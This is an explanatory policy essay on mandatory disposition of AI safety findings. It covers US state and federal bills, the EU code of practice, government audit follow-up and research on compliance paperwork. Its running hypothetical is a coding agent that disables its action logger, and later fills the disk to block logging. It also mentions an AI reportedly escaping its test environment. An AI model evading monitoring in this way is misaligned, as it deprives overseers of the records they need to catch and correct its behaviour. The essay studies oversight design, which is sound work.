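# Should AI developers have to answer every safety finding? Mandatory disposition and the risk of box-ticking

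## What a disposition requirement is and where AI law stands

A disposition requirement is a rule that requires an organisation to record a decision on every safety problem an outside checker reports, usually by a deadline. The organisation may fix the problem, fix part of it, put it off, live with it, or reject the report and give its reasons. Auditors, software inspectors and accident investigators have long experience of such rules, but they are a newer idea in artificial intelligence. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let outside bodies test some of their most capable models, and legislators have begun to set rules for what should happen to the results.

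Supporters of such a rule expect a company that must answer in writing to fix more problems, because it can no longer ignore a report unnoticed. Doubters expect box-ticking, with replies that satisfy the rule but don't reduce the risk. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing exactly what the company would have to do and how much of that AI law already requires.

### One finding, from report to closure

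In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. An external evaluator (a person or body outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety work) gives the agent 200 programming tasks. In nine of them, the agent switches off the program that logs its actions, because logging slows the job down. The evaluator writes this up and sends it to the company. A finding is a specific problem, like this one, that an evaluator, auditor or inspector reports about a system or an organisation. If the evaluator had reported that nobody at the company reads the logs, that would be a finding about the organisation.

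The evaluator also proposes running the logger on a separate machine, where the agent has no permission to touch it. This proposal is a recommendation, which is kept distinct from the finding because a finding can be right even when the recommendation attached to it is wrong. The company may agree that its agent disables the logger and still know a cheaper or better fix.

The company now has to decide what to do, and its recorded decision is the disposition. It could fix the problem by moving the logger, partially fix it by moving the logger only for customers who handle sensitive data, or defer the work to the next version. It could reject the finding, for instance by showing that the evaluator's instructions had mistakenly told the agent to stop any process it liked. Or it could decide that nine runs in 200 is tolerable and release the agent unchanged. If a responsible person signs that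 decision, the company has made a risk acceptance. The signature is useful because a regulator or a court can later ask that person to explain the decision.

Suppose the company moves the logger, reruns the nine bad tasks, sees no more trouble and marks the finding as needing no further action. The finding is now closed, but verified closure also requires someone other than the fixer to check that the fix works. The evaluator runs the original 200 tasks along with 100 new ones. The agent can no longer stop the logger, but in four of the new runs it fills the disk so the logger can't write, and the finding is reopened. The company missed this problem because it tested only the tasks it already knew about.

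A disposition requirement alone does not include that second visit. The company has complied once it records its decision, even if the decision is to do nothing.

### Publishing, answering and fixing

Discussions of AI law often fail to distinguish three duties that a rule can attach to a finding. A duty to publish requires the company to let other people see the finding. A duty to answer requires it to state what it will do about the finding. A duty to fix requires it to change the system, or stop using it, until the problem is gone.

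A company can fulfill any one of these without the others. The developer of the coding agent might publish the evaluator's report, including the nine failures, and release the agent without responding to the findings. It might accept the risk in a careful private letter to the evaluator. Or it might fix the logger without telling anyone there had been a problem.

A disposition requirement is a duty to answer safety findings. Its supporters hope that developers will then fix the problems, but whether they do is an empirical question. A duty to fix, though seemingly more direct, needs somebody with the authority to rule that a finding is correct. If the evaluator has that authority, every mistaken finding forces the developer to make a pointless repair or one that worsens the system. If a regulator has it, the regulator needs staff who can judge the dispute. Under a duty to answer, the developer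 still makes the decision but must explain its reasoning. This is workable with a small regulator, but it is also easy for developers to satisfy with words alone.

### What the existing rules demand

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at the developers of the largest models. Only the Illinois law requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to a federal bill. Virginia has only directed its officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would be feasible.

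Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, describes how its audits will work. The audit requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build models above a set threshold of computing power. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, these developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary, and to send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

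By Levi and colleagues' account, Illinois has created a duty to publish, but the obligations they list do not include a duty to answer the recommendations. Failing to answer them is also absent from their examples of violations that can draw a penalty, which include not having the audit done, not publishing a required document and not reporting a serious incident. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

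The same law may still require some fixes indirectly, because it obliges developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks. If a developer commits in its framework to keeping a working log of everything an agent does, and an auditor finds the log switched off, the auditor has documented a breach and the attorney general can sue over it. But this puts pressure on developers only to do what their own frameworks say. If an auditor found that a company had fully followed a poor framework, nothing in the memorandum's account would oblige the company to respond.

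Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models carry the most serious risks agree to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, and to include the evaluators' available reports in the file they send to the EU's AI Office. In the same file, they justify their view that the model's risks are acceptable. This justification covers the model as a whole, and signatories do not promise to record a decision on each of the evaluators' findings.

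The White House has taken an even looser approach. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (later lists name SpaceX instead of xAI) signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", built around independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord initially had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some in December, according to a White House statement reported by Stan (2026) in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By the end of 2026 each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, a contract with an external auditor and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls,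 and should "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

All of this remains voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and receive the first report two years later without being late. None of the dated commitments covers what a company does with an auditor's findings. The closest is the board meeting, which the companies have promised only to try to hold.

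### The FRONTIER Act's response procedure

Congress has a much more developed scheme before it in H.R. 9925, a bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists two more sponsors from each party. Section 5 of the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains the fullest procedure yet proposed for making an AI developer respond to an outside assessor.

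It applies only to a "very large frontier developer", a company that over the preceding 36 months took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Such a company would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take the work, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

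The IVO judges whether the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. This scope is narrow. It probably covers the agent that switches off its own logger, as evasion of control, if the IVO thinks the consequences could be large enough, but probably not a model that gives dangerous medical advice to one patient at a time.

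At least every six months, the IVO must send an assessment report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. In it, the IVO identifies any deficiencies and recommends corrective actions. Deadlines then start to run. Shorter deadlines apply to supplemental reports, which the IVO must send within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that the actions it recommended would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the Under Secretary has become inaccurate or misleading.

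| Step | After a regular assessment report | After a supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer describes to the IVO the actions it has taken or intends to take | Within 14 days of receiving the report | Within 7 days of receiving the report |
| IVO signs an opinion on whether those actions are adequate | Within 7 days of receiving the description | Within 7 days of receiving the description |
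| Developer reports to the Under Secretary, with the IVO's opinion | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |

The text sets deadlines for reports and opinions, but no date by which a corrective action must be complete. If the IVO reports the logger finding on 1 March, the developer can reply by 15 March that it intends to move the logger to a separate machine in June. By 22 March the IVO signs an opinion on whether this is adequate, and by 31 March the Under Secretary has the developer's report with the opinion included. At that point everyone has met every deadline, but the agent is still switching off its logger.

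The public would see only part of the exchange. Within the same 30 days the developer must publish a summary of the IVO's findings and a redacted copy of the assessment report. That publication clause does not extend to the developer's description of its actions or to the IVO's opinion on them. An outside reader would therefore learn what was wrong and might never learn what the company said about it. The developer's own description is not even on the list of required contents for the regular 30-day report to the Under Secretary, although the Under Secretary could add it by regulation. (After a supplemental report, the developer does have to tell the Under Secretary what it is doing.)

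#### A developer that disagrees

Suppose the developer thinks the IVO is wrong about the logger. Under a full disposition requirement, it would file a rejection with reasons. The July text has no clause for this. The developer must describe what it has done or will do "to implement the corrective actions recommended", which presupposes that it intends to implement them.

One could read that strictly, as an obligation to carry out every recommendation and explain how. The looser reading seems better to me​

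et what the drafters had in mind: the developer may describe a different action, or no action, and the IVO then judges the result. Two features of the text support it. The IVO's opinion concerns whether the developer's actions are adequate to reach an acceptable level of mitigation, and a substitute measure could pass that test. And a clause on licensing protects an IVO whose assessed models turn out to be unsafe, provided that it had recommended adequate corrective actions and the developer failed to implement them. The drafters evidently expected that some developers would not.

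Even on the looser reading, a developer with a good objection has no prescribed place to record it, and the IVO has no duty to address it as such. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act lets very large online platforms refuse audit recommendations if they give reasons.

#### An adverse opinion

If the IVO signs an opinion that the developer's plans are inadequate, the opinion goes to the Under Secretary but does not itself require any further action. A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day if it fails to retain an IVO, denies the IVO access, misses a step in the response procedure, does not publish the assessment report, or materially misrepresents something in its report to the Under Secretary. The list does not include leaving a deficiency in place. A developer could therefore owe up to $14 million for sending its description two weeks late but, on the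 looser reading, owe nothing under this section if it reported truthfully and on time that it planned to do nothing.

Several provisions could put some pressure on developers to take corrective action. The Under Secretary may, but need not, order an extra assessment at any time to check whether a developer has implemented corrective actions. This is the closest the bill comes to verified closure. An applicant for an IVO licence must also submit a plan for assessing the implementation of corrective action, so verification might become routine if the Under Secretary held applicants to a high standard. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase appears in a list of rules about IVOs, and it is unclear whether it refers to corrective action by the developer or by the IVO. If it means the developer, a regulation could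 create a duty to fix problems, which section 5 lacks.

The bill's only explicit way to force a restriction is an emergency order. An IVO that believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text, the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order lasts up to 45 days if based on a preliminary determination, or up to 90 days if based on a full written one, and the 90-day order can be renewed on a fresh finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order.

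Many findings would fall into the wide gap between the signed opinion and the emergency order. For example, an agent that disables its logger in nine runs out of 200 is a serious matter for a company that relies on logs to catch misbehaviour, but it would be hard to call that an impending catastrophe.

#### The separate compliance audit

Section 4 of the bill contains a second kind of outside check, an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It would apply to every "large" developer, a lower tier that starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor describes material deviations and may recommend improvements, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The developer does not have to answer the findings or recommendations. As in Illinois, however,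 it must comply with its framework, so a finding of non-compliance exposes it to a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The tiers are cumulative, so the largest companies would undergo both checks. One company could receive two recommendations about the same logger in the same month, one from the IVO and one from the compliance auditor. It would have to respond to the IVO's within 14 days but would not have to respond to the auditor's at all.

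### The December 2026 bills

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and the deadlines and penalties above come from the July text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the 4 December issue of the newsletter Transformer, reports that the new version still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. It also reports that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

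The clearest change is that the revised bill does not override stronger state laws. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in auditing, independent verification and incident reporting, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the Illinois law among the bill's targets. If Congress passed the revised bill as it stands, the Illinois audits could go ahead in 2028 alongside the federal scheme.

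Two rival proposals come closer to a duty to fix. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Under either bill an unresolved finding could hold up a product, which gives a developer a stronger reason to repair the logger than any deadline for a letter could. Hashim and colleagues see timing as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect only after 18 months.

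## The case for making developers answer every finding

The FRONTIER Act's six sponsors have defended it mainly as a way to bring safety problems into the open. When they introduced the bill in July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", she said in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In their statements, none of the six said what a developer should do once an assessor reports a problem.

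The bill's design nevertheless makes that response important. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for relying on licensed assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This makes the rules flexible, but it also means a developer who leaves a problem in place has broken no technical standard. Much of the law's effect would depend on what the developer does when the assessor objects.

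*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a fuller argument for outside checks. An AI company wants to release its models quickly and decides whether they are safe enough to release, so its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. Outside auditors are better placed to resist that pressure. The paper cites government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety issues that developers fixed before release. It also suggests that companies expecting an outside review may invest in safeguards sooner.

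Brundage and colleagues describe an audit process in which responding is mostly the company's right. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, supply evidence the auditor missed and dispute preliminary conclusions, with arbitration if the two sides can't agree. The auditor documents these responses, recommends fixes for any problems and sends the full report to the company's board. A disposition requirement would make responding a duty as well. The US government worked out the reasoning for this while auditing itself, long before AI.

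### How Washington came to require answers

In 1978 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found $4.3 billion in unresolved audit findings at 34 federal agencies. Three years later the figure for the same agencies was $14.3 billion, according to GAO's *Disappointing Progress In Improving Systems for Resolving Billions in Audit Findings* (1981). Most of the increase came from possible overcharging by oil refiners and fuel suppliers. GAO thought even this total was too low, because many agencies did not track findings until they were resolved.

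GAO also examined 249 findings at ten agencies and concluded that officials had failed to act promptly or properly on 193 of them. It chose findings that involved large sums, including some already open for six months or more, so the result does not represent audit findings in general.

In 1982, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tightened its rules on audit follow-up. OMB's *Audit Followup* (Circular A-50) required each agency to have a follow-up official with "personal responsibility" for seeing that managers responded to audits and made the corrections they had promised. Agencies had six months to resolve a recommendation, and they had to justify any disagreement in writing and keep a complete record.

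A revision by OMB (2024) keeps most of this. An agency may decide that no corrective action is necessary, but it has to explain why, generally within 180 days. The newer text is softer in places, dropping the word "personal" and requiring agencies only to "consider" an official's record on audit follow-up in performance appraisals, where the old circular required them to make sure it counted. The basic reason for such rules, given in GAO's *How to Get Action on Audit Recommendations* (1991), is that an audit brings no benefit until someone carries out its recommendations.

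### What the duty is supposed to change

One case that GAO described in 1981 shows how a finding can go unaddressed. Two agencies had each paid a day care operator $478,000 for the same food costs. Officials at the agency that received the audit report said the double funding wasn't their responsibility, and officials at the other said nobody had told them. The operator kept the money and stayed on both programmes. Something similar could happen with the finding about the coding agent that switches off its own logger. The problem might belong to the team that trained the model, the team that built the software around it, or the security staff who read the logs, and each could reasonably expect another to deal with it. If the company has to name someone responsible for the finding, it must first decide whose problem it is.

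In another case, auditors questioned $298,000 of a grantee's spending. The grantee never replied. More than a year later the agency threatened to suspend its funding, still heard nothing, and then awarded it another $90,000. Ignoring the auditors worked for the grantee, and it may work for an AI developer too. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason not to press for a reply. With a legal deadline, the evaluator wouldn't have to. The deadline would also be easy to enforce, since a regulator can see that a reply is missing without understanding the finding.

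Supporters also want whoever rejects a finding to sign the refusal. GAO's report describes auditors who had complained that a programme meant to reduce grain production was paying farmers to idle dry, barren land, at a cost of $8.4 million in one state in a year. Administrators disagreed and seemed willing to accept the result. They may have had a good reason, and GAO accepted that officials sometimes have valid reasons to reject findings. But it is a reasonable guess that a manager who would happily let the logger finding lapse might hesitate to sign a statement that nine failures in 200 runs are tolerable, and might take the question to someone more senior.

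The written record matters most when circumstances change. One agency's auditors marked an overpayment of almost $100,000 as resolved because the accounting division knew about it. Six months later, GAO found that nobody had entered the debt in the accounts or tried to collect it, and the agency had meanwhile paid the recipient another $258,000. AI companies replace their models often, and a developer could drop the logger finding when it retires the model, even if the next model behaves the same way and the engineer who knew about the problem has left. If the entry stays open, someone has to test the new model before closing the finding.

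Brundage and colleagues propose that every safety certification list the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change. The same rule would suit decisions to accept a risk. A decision to tolerate the logger problem while 50 employees try out the agent would then expire when the company started selling the agent to hospitals.

Finally, the record would help anyone investigating an accident. If the agent destroyed a customer's files during an unlogged run, a court could see when the company learned of the problem, who decided to leave it unfixed, and why. A careful developer might welcome this, because the record would show that it had taken the warning seriously.

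### BreEZe

California had to investigate an over-budget computer project without such a record. The state's Department of Consumer Affairs oversees 40 boards and other bodies that license doctors, nurses and many other workers. In 2009 the department proposed a single computer system, BreEZe, to serve 37 of them for about $28 million. By January 2015 the estimate was $96 million for about half of them. The California State Auditor's *California Department of Consumer Affairs' BreEZe System* (2015) blamed poor planning, above all the system requirements (the list of what the software had to do), which the department had based on earlier projects it had abandoned.

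Two independent reviewers followed the project. A specialist from the California Department of Technology, which oversees the state's IT projects, examined how the department was managing it. A consultant checked, separately from the developer, whether the software did what its users needed, a process called independent verification and validation. In monthly reports between December 2010 and September 2014, the two reviewers raised nearly 180 concerns that the auditor's IT expert classified as significant.

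Some of these came early enough to be useful. In spring 2011, the verification consultant warned that the requirements were inadequate and posed a high risk, but Consumer Affairs went ahead and signed its contracts with the consulting firm Accenture. When future users began testing the system in November 2012, it had 1,682 unresolved issues, and in January 2013 it failed to produce the expected result on the first attempt 61% of the time. The technology department advised more testing, but Consumer Affairs said it had fixed the most critical problems and launched BreEZe in October 2013 with more than 1,000 defects still open.

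The project director told the auditor that he had not always acted on the specialist's reports because he thought many of the comments were factually wrong. His department had not tracked the reviewers' concerns from the start. It responded to the ones the technology department asked about, because it was short of staff and he did not find the reports very meaningful. He also said that Consumer Affairs had complained about the inaccuracies in 2013, but an official at the technology department remembered complaints only about the reports' stern language. Written answers to each concern would have shown who was right.

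The director did at least have an argument about the requirements: the department had deliberately not kept a fixed list because Accenture planned to work out the design in repeated rounds. The auditor's expert agreed that this approach can work, but said the department should have updated the list as the design changed. Under a disposition requirement, the two sides could have had this exchange in 2011, before the contracts were signed, instead of in an audit published in 2015.

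BreEZe is weaker evidence for a duty to answer than it first appears, because the nearly 180 signed replies would have gone to the officials in charge, who already knew about the concerns. The technology department's director said he had met project teams and Consumer Affairs officials every month since June 2012 to discuss them. His department could have suspended or terminated the project, but it never did, and never threatened to in writing. In October 2013 it approved more money with conditions. In July 2014 it approved a further increase, though Consumer Affairs had not met all of those conditions.

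To deal with both failures, the California State Auditor (2015) wanted the technology department to make sure that Consumer Affairs promptly responded to reviewers' concerns and addressed them, and to require an analysis of whether to stop the project. The auditor's second audit, a month later, found that the technology department had no guidance on when to suspend a project or recommend corrective action (California State Auditor, 2015). By October 2016, Consumer Affairs reported that it had a process for documenting its projects' responses (California State Auditor, *Report 2014-116 Recommendation 22 Responses*).

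### What the case assumes

A duty to answer will make AI safer only if someone competent reads the answers, developers can fix what evaluators find, and the findings are mostly right.

BreEZe shows what can happen when the reader has power but doesn't use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first reader would be the licensed assessor, who must give an opinion on the developer's plans. Brundage and colleagues would send full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, though they warn that most governments struggle to hire and keep people with the necessary expertise. The people who write the answers also need to take the readers seriously. In March 2026 OMB's director, Russell Vought, complained that earlier guidance had "overly deferred" to outside bodies such as GAO (Nextgov, *Vought takes aim at GAO in new guidance*, 2026). His complaint doesn't contradict a duty to answer,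 since agencies could always refuse GAO's recommendations, but officials who hear it from the White House may put less effort into their replies.

Fixing an AI model can be harder than fixing ordinary software, because engineers often can't trace a bad tendency to a particular line of code. Supporters can reply that if a company can't train its agent to leave the logger alone, it can still move the logger, restrict who uses the agent, or sign a risk acceptance.

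The assumption that findings are mostly right is the weakest of the three for AI. Many of the auditors whose findings GAO reviewed were comparing payments with the rules for making them. AI evaluators usually have to predict from a small sample of tests how a model will behave in millions of conversations. Brundage and colleagues report that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, have problems with quality and contamination, where a model has already seen the test material in training. Researchers also doubt that some benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Most outside evaluators can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, and the field has no generally accepted, detailed criteria for an audit. In the logger case, the developer would not dispute that the agent switched off the log nine times, but it might argue, perhaps correctly, that the 200 tasks looked nothing like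 its customers' work.

Supporters reasonably reply that a duty to answer leaves the decision with the developer, so a wrong finding requires only a written rejection. If the rejection explains what was wrong with the test, it can help the evaluator design a better one. Letting companies correct errors in the draft, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would remove some bad findings before anyone had to answer them formally.

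This reply depends on wrong findings being rare enough for engineers to give each one proper attention, and on the reader being able to tell a sound rejection from an excuse. If the developer says the evaluator's tasks were unrealistic, checking that may require usage data that only the developer holds. A duty to answer would therefore work much better if auditors also had the deep access to non-public information that Brundage and colleagues want them to have.

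## The case that a duty to answer produces paperwork

A duty to answer could fail even if every finding were right. An evaluator could correctly report that the coding agent switches off its logger, the developer could reply fully and on time, and the agent could keep doing it, because the people who write the replies are not the people who change the agent. Sociologists have described such gaps between paperwork and practice since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and large employers, and safety researchers describe them on building sites today. A more practical worry is that a legal duty could make developers and evaluators, who now work together informally, more guarded.

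### Why organisations separate the form from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations need other people's confidence as well as efficiency, which is why they have so many offices, programmes and procedures that seem to do little for the work. For example, companies set up safety departments because having one makes them look responsible to courts and insurers, whether or not it prevents accidents.

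When an organisation's output is harder for outsiders to judge, its survival depends more on having the structures that people expect. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but can't so easily show that a high school graduate is defective.

General rules then conflict with particular jobs. An organisation that drops the rule loses the confidence of others, and one that follows it strictly hampers its own work. Meyer and Rowan predict that it will keep the rule, keep working as before, and loosen the connection between the two, which they call decoupling. Staff sort out the real work informally, and managers avoid collecting data that would expose the difference. Hospitals, in their example, undertake to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Outside bodies often accept this because taking a credential at face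 value is easier than inspecting the work behind it.

AI safety is more like schooling than like cars, because nobody can inspect a coding agent and see how often it will evade its monitors over a year of use. Anyone can see, however, whether the developer answered 40 findings by the deadline. If Meyer and Rowan are right, the developer will get good at answering and the regulator will be tempted to accept the answers. Doubters therefore count the ease of enforcing a deadline as a flaw, though supporters like it.

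Meyer and Rowan gave examples but no data. They set out six propositions and suggested studies that could test them. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, since staff who act in good faith may fix problems regardless of the paperwork.

Dobbin and Sutton later collected data on 279 American organisations over time and found that new laws on equal opportunity, workplace safety and benefits led them to create departments to manage compliance. Middle managers gradually stopped connecting these departments with the policies that prompted them and began to justify the departments on economic grounds. This is good evidence that legal pressure leads organisations to create compliance departments and that the departments' stated purpose can change, but it doesn't show that the departments were useless.

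Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, was similarly suspicious of auditing. It had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and in *The Audit Society* Power called the results "rituals of verification". Auditors often can't examine the work directly, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it, and the organisation learns to keep records that auditors can check. An auditor could therefore confirm that every finding about an AI model has an owner, a date and a signature without running the model.

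Power based his argument on a broad reading of what had happened in many fields, mainly in Britain. He did not compare audited bodies with similar unaudited ones. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he answers criticisms of the book with a model of how producing an audit trail shapes an organisation. The model helps explain how the ritual could take hold, but not how often it does.

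### When courts accept the form

The legal scholar and sociologist Lauren Edelman studied the problem in the courts, where it could be measured. American civil rights law forbids employers to discriminate, but the statutes don't require any particular office or procedure. Employers set up many anyway, including grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Edelman argues that judges gradually came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. She calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that ideas about compliance start inside companies and then shape the law that governs those companies.

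In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the argument on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge used a structure as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether it worked. Deference rose from 20–30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999.

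Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, then analysed 989 of these opinions and found that employees were less likely to win when judges deferred. With other features of the case held constant, each structure that a judge accepted without examining it was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything, which would reduce an even chance to about one in four. That fall was nearly as large as when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate. Judges accepted almost twice as many structures unexamined as they examined and approved.

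Written opinions can't show whether deference led a judge to favour the employer or only justified a decision the judge had already made. Krieger and colleagues have two reasons to doubt that it was always a justification after the fact. The pattern held after they controlled for judges' politics, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in a type of ruling where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour.

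The worry applies directly to AI. The written record that would help a careful developer in court could also help a careless one. If the coding agent destroyed a customer's files, the company could produce a signed and dated answer to every finding it had received. A judge who knows little about monitoring software agents might well take such a complete record as a sign of care.

But supporters can also draw on this research. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly of which measures changed who became a manager. Diversity training and diversity evaluations did little, but goals and timetables that employers had to account for, such as those in compliance agreements with the federal government, increased the number of women and minority managers. A promise to move the logger by 1 June, with someone outside the company checking on 2 June, resembles those timetables,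 whereas a letter explaining that the company takes logging seriously is more like the training.

### Safety work and the safety of work

The Australian safety researchers Andrew Rae and David Provan make the argument about physical danger in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). They define safety work as activity whose main purpose is managing safety, such as risk assessments, audits and meetings, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is very hard to measure, organisations offer evidence of safety work in its place. Rae and Provan think this evidence serves a purpose, though a different one from preventing injuries. A company that couldn't convince outsiders it was doing enough about safety might be unable to operate at all.

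That paper sets out a model. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) provided field evidence the same year. The team interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher spent more than 240 hours watching safety professionals work. They found no work by these professionals directed at reducing risks to workers, and the professionals often couldn't give an objective for the task they were doing. The result is striking, but it comes from a small group and concerns only the work of safety professionals. Engineers and supervisors in the same organisations may have been reducing risks. The study also offers no comparison with organisations that face fewer demands for proof.

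Provan and Rae (2020), in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, described two ways a demand for proof can do harm. First, it takes time. They had seen site supervisors go from supervising all day to spending half the day preparing paperwork for the next day. Second, filling in the form becomes the task. Many crews have to complete a "Take 5", a short written check for hazards before a job begins. In Provan's description, the apprentice fills it in alone in the truck while everyone else sets up, then collects their initials, so the company has its record even though the crew hasn't discussed the hazards.

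They also described industries in which one safety team manages compliance and another manages safety. An AI company could easily adopt the same structure, with one group that answers evaluators and another that works on the models.

Much of the talk rests on anecdote, and Provan and Rae still want inspectors to enforce physical protections, such as harnesses for people working at height. They also accept that demanding proof is good if producing it makes the company more likely to manage the risk well. That condition is a fair test for AI too. A developer will probably learn something from answering the logger finding if it has to rerun 200 tasks first, but not if it can paste in a paragraph from its safety framework.

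Fixing findings can also make paperwork accumulate. According to the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), construction companies found new requirements easy to add after an incident and hard to remove. Corrective actions after serious events often turned into blanket rules that covered work where the risk didn't arise. An AI developer might respond to the logger finding by making every team sign a weekly logging statement, including teams whose models can't run programs. The developer could then record an answer, a corrective action and a closing date for the evaluator's finding, but it would have added to every team's paperwork.

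### What informal testing offers

The practical objection starts from how outside testing works now. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, described its members' approach in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). It said developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Assessors may rerun a developer's tests, review its methods, attack its safeguards or supply knowledge it lacks.

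The Forum considers reviews of test methods most valuable early on, while the company can still change the design. It also thinks reviews of a company's overall safety argument work best when reviewers and developers go back and forth to clarify difficult points and explore problems. If an assessor reruns a test and discovers that the scoring was faulty or that small changes in wording alter the result, the sensible response is often to call the developer.

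Under an informal arrangement, the evaluator in the logger example notices on a Tuesday that the agent has killed the logging program in three of the first 40 tasks, and messages an engineer. The engineer asks for the transcripts, sees that the agent has permissions it never needed, and removes them on Wednesday. By Friday the evaluator has rerun the tasks, and nobody has written a finding, a recommendation or a disposition.

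Now suppose that anything the evaluator puts in writing starts a 14-day clock, goes to a federal official and may turn up in a lawsuit. The company's lawyers will want to read messages before they go out. They may ask the evaluator to hold everything until the final report and to write "observation" instead of "finding". An evaluator who hopes for another contract has some reason to agree. Engineers become careful about what they admit, and the repair that took a day now waits for a meeting. The company may answer the finding better than before, but the finding is vaguer and arrives later.

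The work also falls on people who are in short supply. The Forum reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models, and that people who combine testing skill with deep knowledge of a field such as biology remain scarce. Inside the company, the engineer who understands the logger is the obvious person both to fix it and to write the answer.

The Forum doesn't draw this conclusion. Its report leaves out assessments for regulatory compliance, so it doesn't argue against a legal duty. It also describes how companies would like testing to work, and it can't establish that informal exchanges are usually as quick and frank as the one in the example. Developers' record of answering findings voluntarily is short and uneven.

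Opposition to the bills in Congress adds little to this case. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported in June 2026 that industry, civil society and labour groups had objected to an earlier discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Groups with such different interests are unlikely to share one complaint, and their opposition to a wide-ranging bill isn't evidence about a duty to answer findings.

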